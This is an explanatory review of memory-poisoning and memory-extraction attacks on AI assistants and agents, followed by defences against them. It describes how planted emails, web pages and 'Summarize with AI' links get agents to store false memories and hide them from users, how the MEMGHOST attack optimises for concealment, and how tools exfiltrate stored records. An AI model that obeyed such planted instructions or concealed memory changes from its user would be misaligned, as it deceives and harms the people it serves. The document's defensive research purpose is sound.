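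Assistants store memories in different ways. In some, the model itself selects what to save. In others, a separate program extracts notes from the conversation afterwards, and some research systems save nearly everything. The attack fails at the storage stage if the model treats the text as untrusted, or if a summary happens to leave out the hostile part.

Hiding the attack matters because a user who notices a false memory can delete it. Assistants often describe what they have just done, and a reply that mentions a memory update may reveal the attack. The attack is easier to hide if the assistant works while the user is away.

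Retrieval is automatic for some notes. Many agents load certain files at the start of every session, and anything in those files reaches the model whatever the user asks. Other notes have to win a search, typically by having embeddings close to the request's. Pulipaka and colleagues reword the false note to improve its chances, choosing the version m with the highest value of

(1/n) × Σ sim(e(m), e(qᵢ))

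where q₁ to qₙ are guesses at what the user might ask later, e computes an embedding and sim measures how close two embeddings are. The restaurant's note would do better if it mentioned colleagues and lunch than if it gave only the restaurant's name. The attacker can do this without seeing the user's memory.

The model may retrieve the planted note but ignore it, give other notes more weight, or recognise the instruction as dangerous. The user may also reject a strange recommendation. In the lunch example, the accurate note about the user's diet would make the model less likely to recommend a steakhouse.

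### The 2024 attack on ChatGPT

Security researcher Johann Rehberger carried out this attack on ChatGPT soon after OpenAI added memory, and he describes it in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024), on his blog Embrace The Red. The victim used ChatGPT's macOS app to open a web page that contained a prompt injection. The injection caused ChatGPT to save an instruction in memory, which it then followed in every new conversation.

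The instruction made ChatGPT display an image from the attacker's server, with the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies built into the image's web address. To fetch the image, the app had to send that address to the server, so the attacker received the text. The image could be invisible. Rehberger had reported this way of leaking data in April 2023, before ChatGPT had memory, when it affected only a single chat. Saving the instruction in memory made the leak continue in later chats.

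OpenAI dealt with the two halves of the attack separately. In December 2023 it added a check on web addresses only to the web version of ChatGPT, and the later macOS app shipped without adequate protection. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He sent a demonstration of the full spyware attack in June, and in September OpenAI released a version of the macOS app that blocked the leak through images.

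At the time of Rehberger's post, a website or document could still make ChatGPT save arbitrary memories despite the fix. In terms of the five steps, OpenAI had removed one harmful effect but left storage open, so a planted memory could still produce false answers or biased recommendations. The attack worked on a widely used commercial product, in a demonstration by one researcher. OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory, and Rehberger's results don't show how the current system would respond.

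### Companies that plant recommendations

By early 2026, ordinary businesses were trying to influence assistants' memories for marketing. In February, Microsoft reported that its researchers had found 50 distinct prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies, in links to AI assistants seen in email traffic over 60 days. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law, and one sold security products.

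Most of the links sat behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request that also included an instruction to remember the company, often as a trusted or authoritative source. The most aggressive prompts contained instructions to save whole passages of advertising copy. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning and compares it to the tricks websites use to climb search rankings.

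Every company in the sample was a real business, not a criminal group. Many probably saw the buttons as routine marketing, since free tools for making them were offered as a way to "build presence in AI memory". The website owners who polluted visitors' advertising profiles had a similar commercial motive, but they needed hidden frames and some knowledge of ad networks, while adding these buttons takes only a plug-in.

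Microsoft's findings are good evidence that companies want to plant false memories in AI assistants, but weak evidence that the method works. Microsoft counted 50 differently worded prompts, which doesn't show how many people received the links, clicked them or had a false memory planted in their assistant. The company adds that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. The sample also came only from email, so it can't show how common the buttons are on the web.

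A successful attempt could do more harm than an advertisement, because users may mistake the promotion for the assistant's own judgement. Some of the prompts promoted sources of health or financial advice. Microsoft also notes that many of the sites had comment sections or forums. An assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there the same way, and those comments could include further attacks.

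### One email to a personal agent

Experiments in 2026 measured these attacks from the storage of a false memory onward. The most complete comes from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, which tests attacks on personal agents that read email and keep long-term notes. The paper introduces a set of test cases called WHISPERBENCH and an attack called MEMGHOST.

Each test case in WHISPERBENCH has an inbox with one malicious email among harmless ones, a false memory that the attacker wants to plant, and a question for a later session. The false memories include facts and preferences, and could lead to physical harm, financial loss, misinformation, weaker computer security or disrupted work. The agent collects its mail from a real mail server. An attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, doesn't reveal this in its visible reply, and answers the later question differently because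 of it.

The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. To prepare, the attacker practises on a simulated agent with its own inbox and memory files. A small language model writes candidate emails, and another model scores what happens. The score is

R = R(storage) × (R(concealment) + λ)

where λ is a small constant. An email that saves nothing scores zero. Thanks to λ, an email that plants the memory but fails to hide it still earns a little, which gives the model something to improve on. A note in a file that the agent loads every time counts five times as much as one that the agent would have to search for. After this training, the model can write an email for a new false memory in one attempt.

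The researchers used 52 of the 108 cases for training and tested MEMGHOST on the other 56. When the agent checked mail unattended, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases (49 of 56) on OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% (40 of 56) on a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK. The attack succeeded less often when a user had asked the agent to check the mail and could read its reply, as the table shows.

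| Model | Full success, unattended | Stored, user present | Concealed, user present | Full success, user present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

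MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory almost every time but usually revealed that it had done so, because it tended to include its private reasoning in its replies. The researchers conclude that users may find planted memories harder to notice as developers train agents to report only results.

Concealment also failed more often when the user asked the agent to check mail and list what it had done. Full success fell to 1.8% (one case in 56) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and to 23.2% on the Claude agent with Sonnet 4.6. OpenClaw still saved the false memory 67.9% of the time, so the user would have had to read the reply and then remove the note.

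Simple attacks did much worse. Five handwritten methods, all based on an undisguised request to save the memory silently, never got it stored on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. A search method that revised each email up to 50 times on the simulated agent succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-5.4 unattended and never on Sonnet 4.6. The strongest models in the experiment had evidently learned to refuse crude attempts, but they were still vulnerable to a trained attacker.

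MEMGHOST also worked on agents that it hadn't been trained on. With GPT-5.4 and no user present, it succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes. Replacing OpenClaw's memory files with Mem0, a system that stores extracted facts and searches them by embedding, left the success rate at 85.7%.

The way the cases were selected somewhat inflates these figures. The researchers started with 200 candidate false memories, inserted each directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour. Nearly half the candidates therefore had no effect on behaviour even when storage was guaranteed. An attacker could discard weak candidates in the same way, but one who wanted to plant a particular lie might find that it doesn't work. The experiment also began with the email already in the inbox, so it didn't test spam filters, and it didn't follow the memories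 through weeks of normal use.

### GhostWriter, and why the figures differ

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack called GhostWriter on office assistants that handle email and calendars. In one scenario, an email claims that a colleague has a new email address. The assistant saves the address and, when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, sends the message to the attacker.

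The team ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems from the research literature, each with four language models, and repeated every test five times. The agents began with memories of a simulated five-day working week. On average, they stored the hostile content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

These systems save most of what they process, which makes the high storage figure less alarming. Three of the five stored the attack every time. The other two, Mem0 and ExpeL, transform material before saving it and sometimes lost the hostile part. ExpeL, which keeps records of past attempts at tasks, was also the least likely to act on the attack, with rates between 28% and 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because it treats a memory as a past example rather than an established fact.

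The wording of the attack also affected its success. Torres and colleagues compared direct orders with false facts and polite requests. The politer versions were less likely to make an agent exceed its authority, for instance by sending an email without the review the user had required, probably because the agent took them as optional. On Llama, they were also less successful than orders at corrupting information or secretly copying messages to an outsider, while on the other models some success rates for these attacks rose and others fell.

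MEMGHOST and GhostWriter were tested under different conditions, so their respective figures of 87.5% and 60% don't show that MEMGHOST is the better attack. MEMGHOST's test was stricter in requiring concealment, which Torres and colleagues didn't measure, but easier in other respects. WHISPERBENCH contains only false memories that had already worked on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the same combination that produced the 87.5%. GhostWriter's 60% is an average over 20 combinations of memory system and model, some of which struggled to carry out even the user's honest requests.

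The storage figures aren't directly comparable either. MEMGHOST depended on an agent writing a note, which it could decline to do, while most of GhostWriter's targets saved incoming material automatically. The models also differed, and GhostWriter's included GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, which are much smaller than the leading commercial models. A fair comparison would test both attacks on the same agents with the same false memories, which neither team did.

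### Results on newer models

Test results on later models vary widely between developers and between kinds of attack. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote one template that an attacker could combine with any false memory and hide in many kinds of document. They tested whether models would save the false memory in 700 pairings of a memory with a realistic document, such as a news article, a legal filing or computer code. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 up to 95%. Once an agent had retrieved such a memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model.

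Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the template far better, saving the false memory in only 15 of the 200 tests where it concerned an agent's actions. Yet MEMGHOST planted false memories in an agent running the same model in 73.2% of unattended cases. The agents and false memories were different, but the attack also differed, since MEMGHOST writes a new email for each memory. A model's resistance to one attack is therefore poor evidence that it will resist another.

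Gadgil and colleagues placed hostile instructions directly in the files that coding agents read as memory, skipping the first half of the chain. They ran ten trials for each model and instruction. GPT-5.5 followed an instruction to recommend a particular credit card in all ten, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Both models refused to write code that would expose the user's private login key. But Opus installed an outdated software package with known security flaws in nine trials and GPT-5.5 did so in eight, presumably because installing a specified version is a normal part of programming.

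Models that refused a planted instruction didn't always delete it. In longer tests with the credit card instruction, Opus usually warned the user that the line looked like an attack and offered to delete it, but the line remained at the end of nine runs out of ten. A user who later switched to a weaker model would expose that model to the same text. When the package instruction was the only one planted, GPT-5.2 didn't install the flawed package, but in one case it made the problem worse by moving the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace.

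Gadgil and colleagues also say that outside content rarely got agents to change these files, though they base this on an initial exploration, not a full experiment. Their finding is consistent with the MEMGHOST study, in which handwritten attacks failed. But the trained attack in that study succeeded, which suggests that a more determined attempt to change the files might have worked.

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, used outside text, images and PDFs to plant a hostile rule in the memories of OpenClaw and Claude Code. They ran both agents on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results don't apply to Claude. The agents stored the rule in 73.7% of trials on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code. In new sessions, the rule caused a leak of private information in 55.5% of trials on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code, for example by adding the attacker to a calendar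 event. The leak rate on Claude Code is higher than its storage rate, so the later trials must have begun with the rule already in memory. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough overall success rate of 41% on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code.

Plain text was the most effective format. OpenClaw stored 99.4% of the rules that arrived as text, compared with 67.2% from PDFs and 54.5% from images. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because an agent needs a tool to read a PDF or an image and is more likely to treat a tool's output as untrusted. A test limited to one session could easily miss the danger. Claude Code running Qwen3-Max leaked information in 6.4% of trials during the original session, but in 70% of later trials.

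### What happens in a memory that is already full

Most of these experiments used new or lightly filled memories, in which a planted note competes with few other entries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens as an agent keeps working. The researchers inserted one piece of hostile text into something the agent read, then followed the agent through a series of ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and team messaging. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, a later model than GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, with five memory systems.

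In the simplest version, with short histories and tasks of a single type, the hostile text affected between 8% of later tasks (with the Graphiti memory system) and 21% (with A-MEM). Much of the difference came from how often each system retrieved the text, which was in 33% of later tasks for Graphiti and 90% for A-MEM. Once the agent had the text, it acted on it about 23% of the time with either system. When Yang and colleagues tuned the attack to each memory system, the range rose to between 9% and 46%.

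In a follow-up test, each memory held about 48 harmless conversations before the attack, and the types of task were mixed. The attack's effect on later tasks dropped sharply.

| Memory system | Attack stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
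| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Storage remained above 95% in four of the five systems, so an experiment that measured only storage would have missed the change. In Letta, the clearest case, the attack affected about 15% of later tasks when there were no earlier conversations and none when there were, with the same mixture of tasks. This is probably because the existing notes made the hostile text unlikely to reach the part of memory that Letta always shows the model.

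How reassuring this is depends on what the attacker wants. A company that hopes to appear in every recommendation would gain little from influencing 5% of tasks. A thief who needs to divert one payment would care more that the attack on Memora worked at least once in 45% of runs, as the last column shows. A difference in testing also helps explain GhostWriter's much higher rate. Torres and colleagues tested each false memory with a request chosen to trigger it, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many unrelated to the attack.

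The hostile text also spread within the memory. An agent that acted on it could save a record of what it had done, and that record then contained the instruction too. Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of the tasks that retrieved hostile text retrieved at least one such record before tuning, and 37% to 63% did after tuning. A user who deleted the original note could therefore still have a poisoned memory.

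## Protecting stored memory from tampering

An assistant should trust a stored note no more than the source it came from. In the lunch example, a restaurant's email led the assistant to save a note that the user always holds team lunches there. Only the user can confirm this, so the assistant should treat the note as the restaurant's claim, no matter how many times it rephrases the note.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, express this rule as a limit on each claim q in memory:

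a(q) ≤ min a(oᵢ)

where o₁ to oₙ are the sources that support the claim and a is their authority. They rank sources from unknown, through outside material, trusted tools and the user's history, up to facts the user has confirmed and the system's own records. A claim that combines an email with a remark by the user gets only the email's authority. A claim can rise above this limit only through a recorded confirmation, which covers one kind of action on one target.

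### How a summary loses its source

Suppose an email thanks the user for always bringing the team to lunch. The assistant summarises the inbox and saves "User holds team lunches at this restaurant". The note repeats the email's claim correctly but doesn't mention the email, so a month later it looks like something the user said. Xu and colleagues call this provenance laundering, where provenance is the record of where an item came from and who had authority to add it.

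In one of their tests, a small open model wrote memories based on hostile outside text. The agent later took the attacker's chosen action in only 8.3% of the attacks, but 99% of the memories presented the outside text as the user's history, an established procedure or a confirmation. Summaries can also make claims seem more authoritative when nobody is attacking. In an experiment Lin and colleagues describe, saved notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

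*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two other ways to hide a source. A trusted tool may repeat hostile text, as when a calendar app returns the text of an invitation from the restaurant. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

### Filtering the email

The first chance to stop the false note is when the email arrives. A filter can check outside text for signs of prompt injection and block any that looks suspicious before the assistant acts on it. This helps against crude attacks, but the restaurant's email contains no instructions and looks like ordinary marketing.

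Torres and colleagues ran two such filters on the messages from their GhostWriter attack. The first, a model trained to detect injections, caught none of the messages. The second, GPT-5.4-mini prompted to look for injections, caught 85% of the messages containing direct orders, but only 6% of those containing false claims or polite requests.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* reports tests of its MEMGHOST attack against defences at three points:

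| Defence | Where it works | Result against MEMGHOST |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | Inspects each email | Missed 91.6% of attacks |
| Meta-SecAlign | A model trained to ignore instructions in outside material | Saved the false memory 49.1% of the time |
| AgentDoG | Reviews everything the agent did against the user's task | Missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% on the Claude agent |

Meta-SecAlign's figure of 49.1% is slightly below the range for the undefended models (52% to 98%), but it is a different model, so its training may not explain the difference. The figure is consistent with a test on all 108 cases but not with one on only the 56 that MEMGHOST hadn't trained on, so it probably overstates the attack's success somewhat.

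A stricter filter would block more attacks but also more useful mail, because a colleague who really has a new address sends an email much like an impostor's.

### Deciding what to save

The next checkpoint comes just before the assistant saves the note. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry, which offers three sets of rules for this decision. The loosest asks a language model only whether the note will be useful. The middle one asks the model to score four things from 0 to 1: how identifiable and internal the origin is (o), how reliable the information is (r), how much the type of content could steer the agent (t) and how useful the note would be (u). AM-Sentry then saves the note if

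0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t × (1 − o) < 0.6

An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2 and an instruction has a type score of 1, so an instruction from such an email scores 0.8 on the second test and fails. A preference has a type score of 0.5, so the restaurant's note scores 0.4 and passes. Plain facts have a type score of 0 and pass whatever their source. Only the first test can stop a false fact, and a note that looks essential passes it even with a reliability score of 0. This weakness may help explain why the middle rules still let in at least 70% of GhostWriter's memories on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

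Under the strictest rules, a model checks each note against a seven-point list and rejects any that seems likely to redirect messages, leak information or otherwise change the agent's behaviour. A second model then looks for signs that hostile text has manipulated the first. These rules let in an average of 15% of the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini, compared with about 98% across all models when there was no defence. On the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B they let in 77%, so the checklist depends on a capable model to apply it.

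*MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) describes a system that can hold a note for a person to review, instead of only saving or blocking it. The system weighs the note's source, its wording, the user's access rights and how many of an organisation's computer systems the note could affect. It quarantines everything from an unverified outside source, whatever the content.

MemSentry stopped every outside attack in a test on scenarios written by GPT-4, but that result follows from the quarantine rule. The full set had 300 outside messages and 300 attacks, so few if any of the outside messages can have been harmless. The test therefore barely measures how much ordinary mail the rule would quarantine. The rule would stop the restaurant's false note, but it would also stop a new client's message that a meeting has moved.

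Verified insiders are a harder case for MemSentry, which never quarantines their notes and can only send them to review. When the insider had access to everything, the best of four text classifiers sent a person 91% of the notes that needed review, and the worst sent under 3%. Roy and Basu also wrote ten pairs of nearly identical requests that required different decisions, such as one with the owner's approval attached and one without. No classifier got more than three pairs right.

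### Labels that survive a summary

A more reliable way to judge a note is by its source, which the software should record when the note arrives. The software should label the source according to the channel the note came through, so that anything from the mail account counts as outside material, even text presented as a quote from the user. When the assistant summarises an email, the summary should keep the email's label.

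The source label has to be stored outside the text that the model writes. Xu and colleagues tried checking for signs of the source after an ordinary summary, but the summary had already removed them, so the check stopped no attacks. They also wrote the source into the notes without enforcing it. With one small model, attacks then succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for ordinary notes. Telling a model that a note came from a stranger evidently doesn't ensure that it will treat the note cautiously.

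Louck tested the logic of such labels with TLA+, a language for describing a system so that a program can check every state the system can reach. The model had three memory slots and up to two sessions. The checker found a way for an attacker to trigger a forbidden action if the system judged notes by their text, or by links to earlier notes that a summary could break. It found no such attack in the 3,270 reachable states when labels were fixed to the original source and there were strict rules for raising a note's authority. Louck extends the result to larger memories with an argument that is partly machine-checked and partly worked out by hand.

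The proof assumes that the labels are correct. A "Summarize with AI" button puts a company's words into a message that is sent as the user's, so a system that labels text by the channel it came through would give those words the user's authority. To prevent this, the assistant would have to label text from a link separately from text the user typed.

Labels can make useful notes harder to use, even though they don't delete anything. In Louck's design, a tool's output gets the lowest trust level of anything that went into it. If the assistant summarises a morning's work that includes one email from a stranger, the entire summary may get that email's low trust level unless the system tracks each claim separately.

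### Checking notes at retrieval

Suppose the false note is now in memory, and the user asks where to take six colleagues. AM-Sentry can screen the notes retrieved for this request before they reach the assistant. It drops notes that are irrelevant, contain instructions without a trusted source, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. It might catch the restaurant's note if the label is still there, but without the label the note could pass because it is relevant, politely worded and easy to believe.

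Together, the strictest saving rules and this screen cut GhostWriter's success rate from about 60% overall to less than 12% on three models and 20% on Llama. In tests of one memory system on a simulated working week, the match between the agent's answers and the correct ones fell only slightly, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition, and their attacker didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could present an instruction as a useful fact.

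Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) separately tested two checks that use a language model to look for suspected poison, one when memories are saved and the other when they are retrieved. For the security part of their *HEAMS* benchmarks, they put 360 poisoned memories of six types into MilaMem, their own memory system, and counted how often the agent's answers were unaffected.

| Checks in use | Attacks resisted | Attacks resisted, worst type |
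|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| At saving | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| At retrieval | 82.2% | 65.0% |
| Both | 88.6% | 68.3% |

Adding a second check helped less than it would have if the two checks missed attacks independently. In that case, only about 4% of the attacks would have influenced an answer when both were on, but 11.4% did. The checks seem to miss the same kinds of attacks, probably because both ask a language model to judge whether text looks malicious. A check based on labels might add more protection than a second check of the wording.

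The security test didn't measure how many harmless memories the checks would remove, but another HEAMS test gives some idea, though it used different rules. Users barred MilaMem from keeping certain kinds of information, such as facts about their health, and a language model enforced the ban. The system could still recall at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts, but it also lost 15.5% of the permitted ones.

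### Limiting what a memory can trigger

The assistant may still treat the false note as true, so the next defence limits what it can do as a result. Xu and colleagues place a gate between the assistant and its tools. The gate lets the assistant look something up on the basis of a note from outside material, but requires a fact or action that the user has confirmed before it can send a message, buy something or change a password. The assistant could suggest the restaurant because of the email, but it couldn't pay a deposit without the user's confirmation.

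The gate matches the details of the action to the notes that support them. If the user once confirmed a payment to a different restaurant, that confirmation doesn't count. When several notes might support an action, the gate bases its decision on the least trusted one.

On one set of synthetic attacks, the agent took the forbidden action 93.3% of the time without a defence and never with the gate. It also carried out every harmless action that users had confirmed. Like MemSentry's perfect score, these results mostly follow from the design, since the gate blocks any risky action that has no confirmation on record. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they removed 20% of the source labels instead, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of the harmless actions.

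Louck's version also lets the agent act on outside information if two independent trusted sources agree, such as a company's supplier register and its bank, or if the user approves the exact action. Each approval works once and covers a specific recipient and amount. In tests on eight leading models, attacks that hid their source succeeded up to 68% of the time against older defences and never against this one. The agent could still do all its legitimate tasks.

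Gates do little about biased advice. Recommending a restaurant is a low-risk action in both designs, and Louck says that a system can show where a biased claim came from but can't rule out its influence. The companies that put memory instructions behind summary buttons mostly wanted to be recommended, so a gate wouldn't stop them. A gate also relies on users to read each approval request, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure how quickly people tire of this and approve everything.

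### Restoring an earlier version

If every check fails, the user needs a way to repair the damage. A system that keeps dated versions of its memory can restore the one from before the restaurant's email, as long as somebody can work out when the email arrived. This removes the false note and everything the assistant derived from it, but also every legitimate note made since then. It can't recover a deposit that the assistant has already paid.

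Later deletions also have to survive the restoration. Suppose the user deletes a note about their health on Tuesday, then restores Monday's version on Friday to get rid of the restaurant. The health note shouldn't come back. Lin and colleagues state the requirement as

restored memory = P(old memory)

where P applies every deletion and change of access since the old version.

The alternative is to trace and remove only the notes derived from the bad one. This repair loses much less useful memory when each summary covers only a few turns of conversation. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that makes every memory derived from a deleted source unreadable. Forgetting 1% of the turns in a set of conversations erased 73% of the derived memories when the assistant had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. Until the system rebuilt its summaries,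 its question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 in the first case and from 31.8 to 30.7 in the second.

### What a memory system should be able to prove

Outsiders need a way to check that a developer actually provides the protections it promises. Lin and colleagues propose a specification called Verifiable Memory Governance, which sets out five properties that an auditor could test.

The first two concern the origin of each note. Write authorisation means that every note comes from an authenticated source with permission to add it. Provenance visibility means that an auditor can trace each note back through any summaries and mergers to the original event. An auditor would trace the lunch note to the restaurant's email.

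Principal-scoped retrieval means that a request returns only notes that the person or program making it may see. Rollbackability is the ability to restore an old version without undoing later deletions. Verified forgetting limits the chance of recovering a deleted item:

Pr(a test question exposes the item) ≤ ε

where the auditor fixes ε before the test. The auditor must also show that the item was in memory to begin with, or a system could pass by never having learned it.

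An empty memory would have all five properties, so Lin and colleagues add a test of usefulness. The agent must do better on tasks that need memory than the same agent with its memory switched off.

A system can meet the specification and still be unsafe if its developer sets weak rules. If the policy allows any email to add a preference, the restaurant's note counts as authorised. The proof also covers only the parts of the system that the developer declares, so an auditor should ask whether those include backups, search indexes and cached summaries.

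### Controls in current products

Microsoft lists four kinds of protection for Copilot and its Azure AI services. They block known patterns of prompt injection, separate the user's instructions from outside content, let users see and control saved memories, and monitor for new kinds of attack. These roughly match the filtering and memory controls described above. In its post, Microsoft gives no success rates and doesn't say whether Copilot keeps a source label on each memory or can restore an earlier version.

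Copilot users can open a list of saved memories in the settings, remove single entries or turn the feature off. Microsoft also gives companies search queries that find links in email and Teams messages that lead to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Another query shows who clicked on such links, so that a security team can ask those people to check their saved Copilot memories.

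A temporary chat in ChatGPT doesn't use a note that an attacker has planted in memory, but the note stays there for later conversations. Disconnecting an email account is a more lasting restriction because attackers can no longer plant notes through email, but the assistant can then no longer help with mail.

### Will users look?

Memory pages protect users only if users read them. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* assumes that users of personal agents rarely do. This assumption is reasonable because the messaging window doesn't show the notes, but the researchers didn't measure how often users read them. Microsoft advises users to check their memories and delete suspicious entries, but it also says in the same post that people who suspected a problem wouldn't know how to check or fix it.

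Recognising a false note can be harder than reading through all the notes. In the two audits of ChatGPT's older memory, people averaged about 26 saved notes in one and 9 in the other, which would take a few minutes to read. A user knows whether they always hold team lunches at one restaurant, but may not remember a colleague's email address well enough to notice one wrong letter. A note that lists a website as a trusted source may look like something the assistant worked out itself.

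Asking the assistant what it remembers is less reliable than reading the list of stored memories. Goel and colleagues scored such answers from five memory systems for completeness, accuracy and correct sources. The scores ranged from 65.9% to 84%.

### Do corrections and deletions work?

An assistant may keep a false note even after the user asks it to forget the note. In HEAMS, MilaMem carried out 47% of deletion requests, Letta 19% and the other three systems none. No system carried out more than 3.7% of requests to change a fact.

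The test was strict, because to pass a correction the agent had to stop mentioning the old fact and also update other facts that depended on it. Goel and colleagues also reached each system through a common interface that left out some of the system's own features, such as Mem0's ability to delete a record by its ID. The results show that asking an agent in conversation to change or delete a memory is unreliable, but they don't show that a delete button would fail. They also don't cover ChatGPT or Copilot.

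Deleting a memory may not remove every copy of it. Lin and colleagues note that a deleted item can survive in raw conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores. MilaMem hides deleted memories from search but keeps them in its raw log. Goel and colleagues also cite a benchmark called Bemula, in which no system fully succeeded on more than 1.5% of requests to forget. The systems either left the information recoverable or deleted far more than the user had asked.

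A user who wants to remove the restaurant's note should therefore delete it from the memory page, then ask about team lunches in a new conversation. If the restaurant still comes up, the assistant may have a second copy of the note. If it doesn't, a second copy is less likely but still possible, since a different question might retrieve it.

### Legal rights over a profile

Whatever controls a company offers, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain a copy of the personal data the company holds about them, have inaccurate data corrected and, in many circumstances, have data erased. The company normally has a month to respond. If the data came from somebody else, the person can also ask for any available information about the source. A user could ask where the note about team lunches came from, but a company that hadn't recorded the source would have little to tell them.

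The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company needs for legal claims. Other legal duties can also prevent deletion, such as the US court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats. These rights are of little use to someone who runs a personal agent on their own computer, because they hold the memory and have to clean it up themselves.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Forged clicks in a victim's history wouldn't affect that version, but fake accounts could still push an item up a list of popular items. The rule covers recommender systems, so it doesn't give people a general right to use an AI assistant without its memory.

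## Inferring private facts from personalised outputs

Protecting the write path helps keep a profile accurate, but an outsider who can't open the profile may still learn what it contains. In an extraction attack, the outsider makes the system reproduce stored text about the user, such as the note "User is vegetarian". In an inference attack, the outsider deduces the same fact from outputs that don't state it, such as a run of meatless lunch suggestions.

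Hiding the stored text or replacing it with a short summary leaves an extraction attack little to copy, but it doesn't prevent inference, because the system still uses what it knows about the user, such as the fact that they are vegetarian, to personalise its outputs. If the output is y = f(x, P), where x is the request and P is the stored information about the user, someone who sees y for enough different requests can estimate P, even if P is a list of numbers that nobody can read.

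### Extracting an agent's memory

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes MEXTRA, an extraction attack on agents that store past requests and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for each new task. The attacker is an ordinary user whose prompts ask for the retrieved examples instead of an answer. The prompts also specify a form of output the agent can produce, since some agents, such as shopping agents, may only be able to search and click. Each prompt can expose only the few records the agent retrieves for it, so the attacker varies the wording to reach others.

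The researchers stored 200 past requests in each of two agents running GPT-4o. Thirty prompts extracted 50 requests from an agent for hospital records and 26 from a shopping agent. When the prompts didn't specify the form of output, the totals fell to 36 and 6. Agents leaked more if they retrieved more records at a time, or if they matched requests by spelling instead of by meaning, using embeddings. With 50 prompts, the attack extracted over 30% of the stored requests from agents that matched by spelling and over 10% from those that matched by meaning.

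Both agents kept all their users' records in one memory. Giving each user a separate memory blocks MEXTRA, because the attacker's prompts then retrieve only the attacker's own records. *Isolated but Exposed* bypasses this separation with a malicious tool that runs inside the victim's session. The agent searches its memory for records related to whatever the tool returns, so the tool can steer the search by returning a word such as "diabetes". An instruction the tool planted earlier makes the agent send the retrieved records to the tool.

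The attack, called SPORE, plants the instruction only once, because if every reply from the tool repeated it, the replies would have similar embeddings and keep retrieving the same records. Agents typically cap tool calls at 5 to 20 per request, so SPORE leaves a note in memory that restarts the attack later. In simulations with GPT-5-mini, it extracted 80% of the records when the tool could run without limit and 47% when the user triggered it only 20 times.

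### What a summary protects

Attackers can extract less private information from an agent that stores summaries instead of whole conversations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid random codes in 500 chat histories and counted how often an attacker could recover a code exactly. When the agents stored the user's full messages, the attacker recovered 73% of the codes from an agent running Gemma 3 12B and 70% from one running GPT-4o-mini. When the agents stored only key facts, those rates fell to 29% and 28%, while accuracy on ordinary questions about the user dropped by only about five percentage points.

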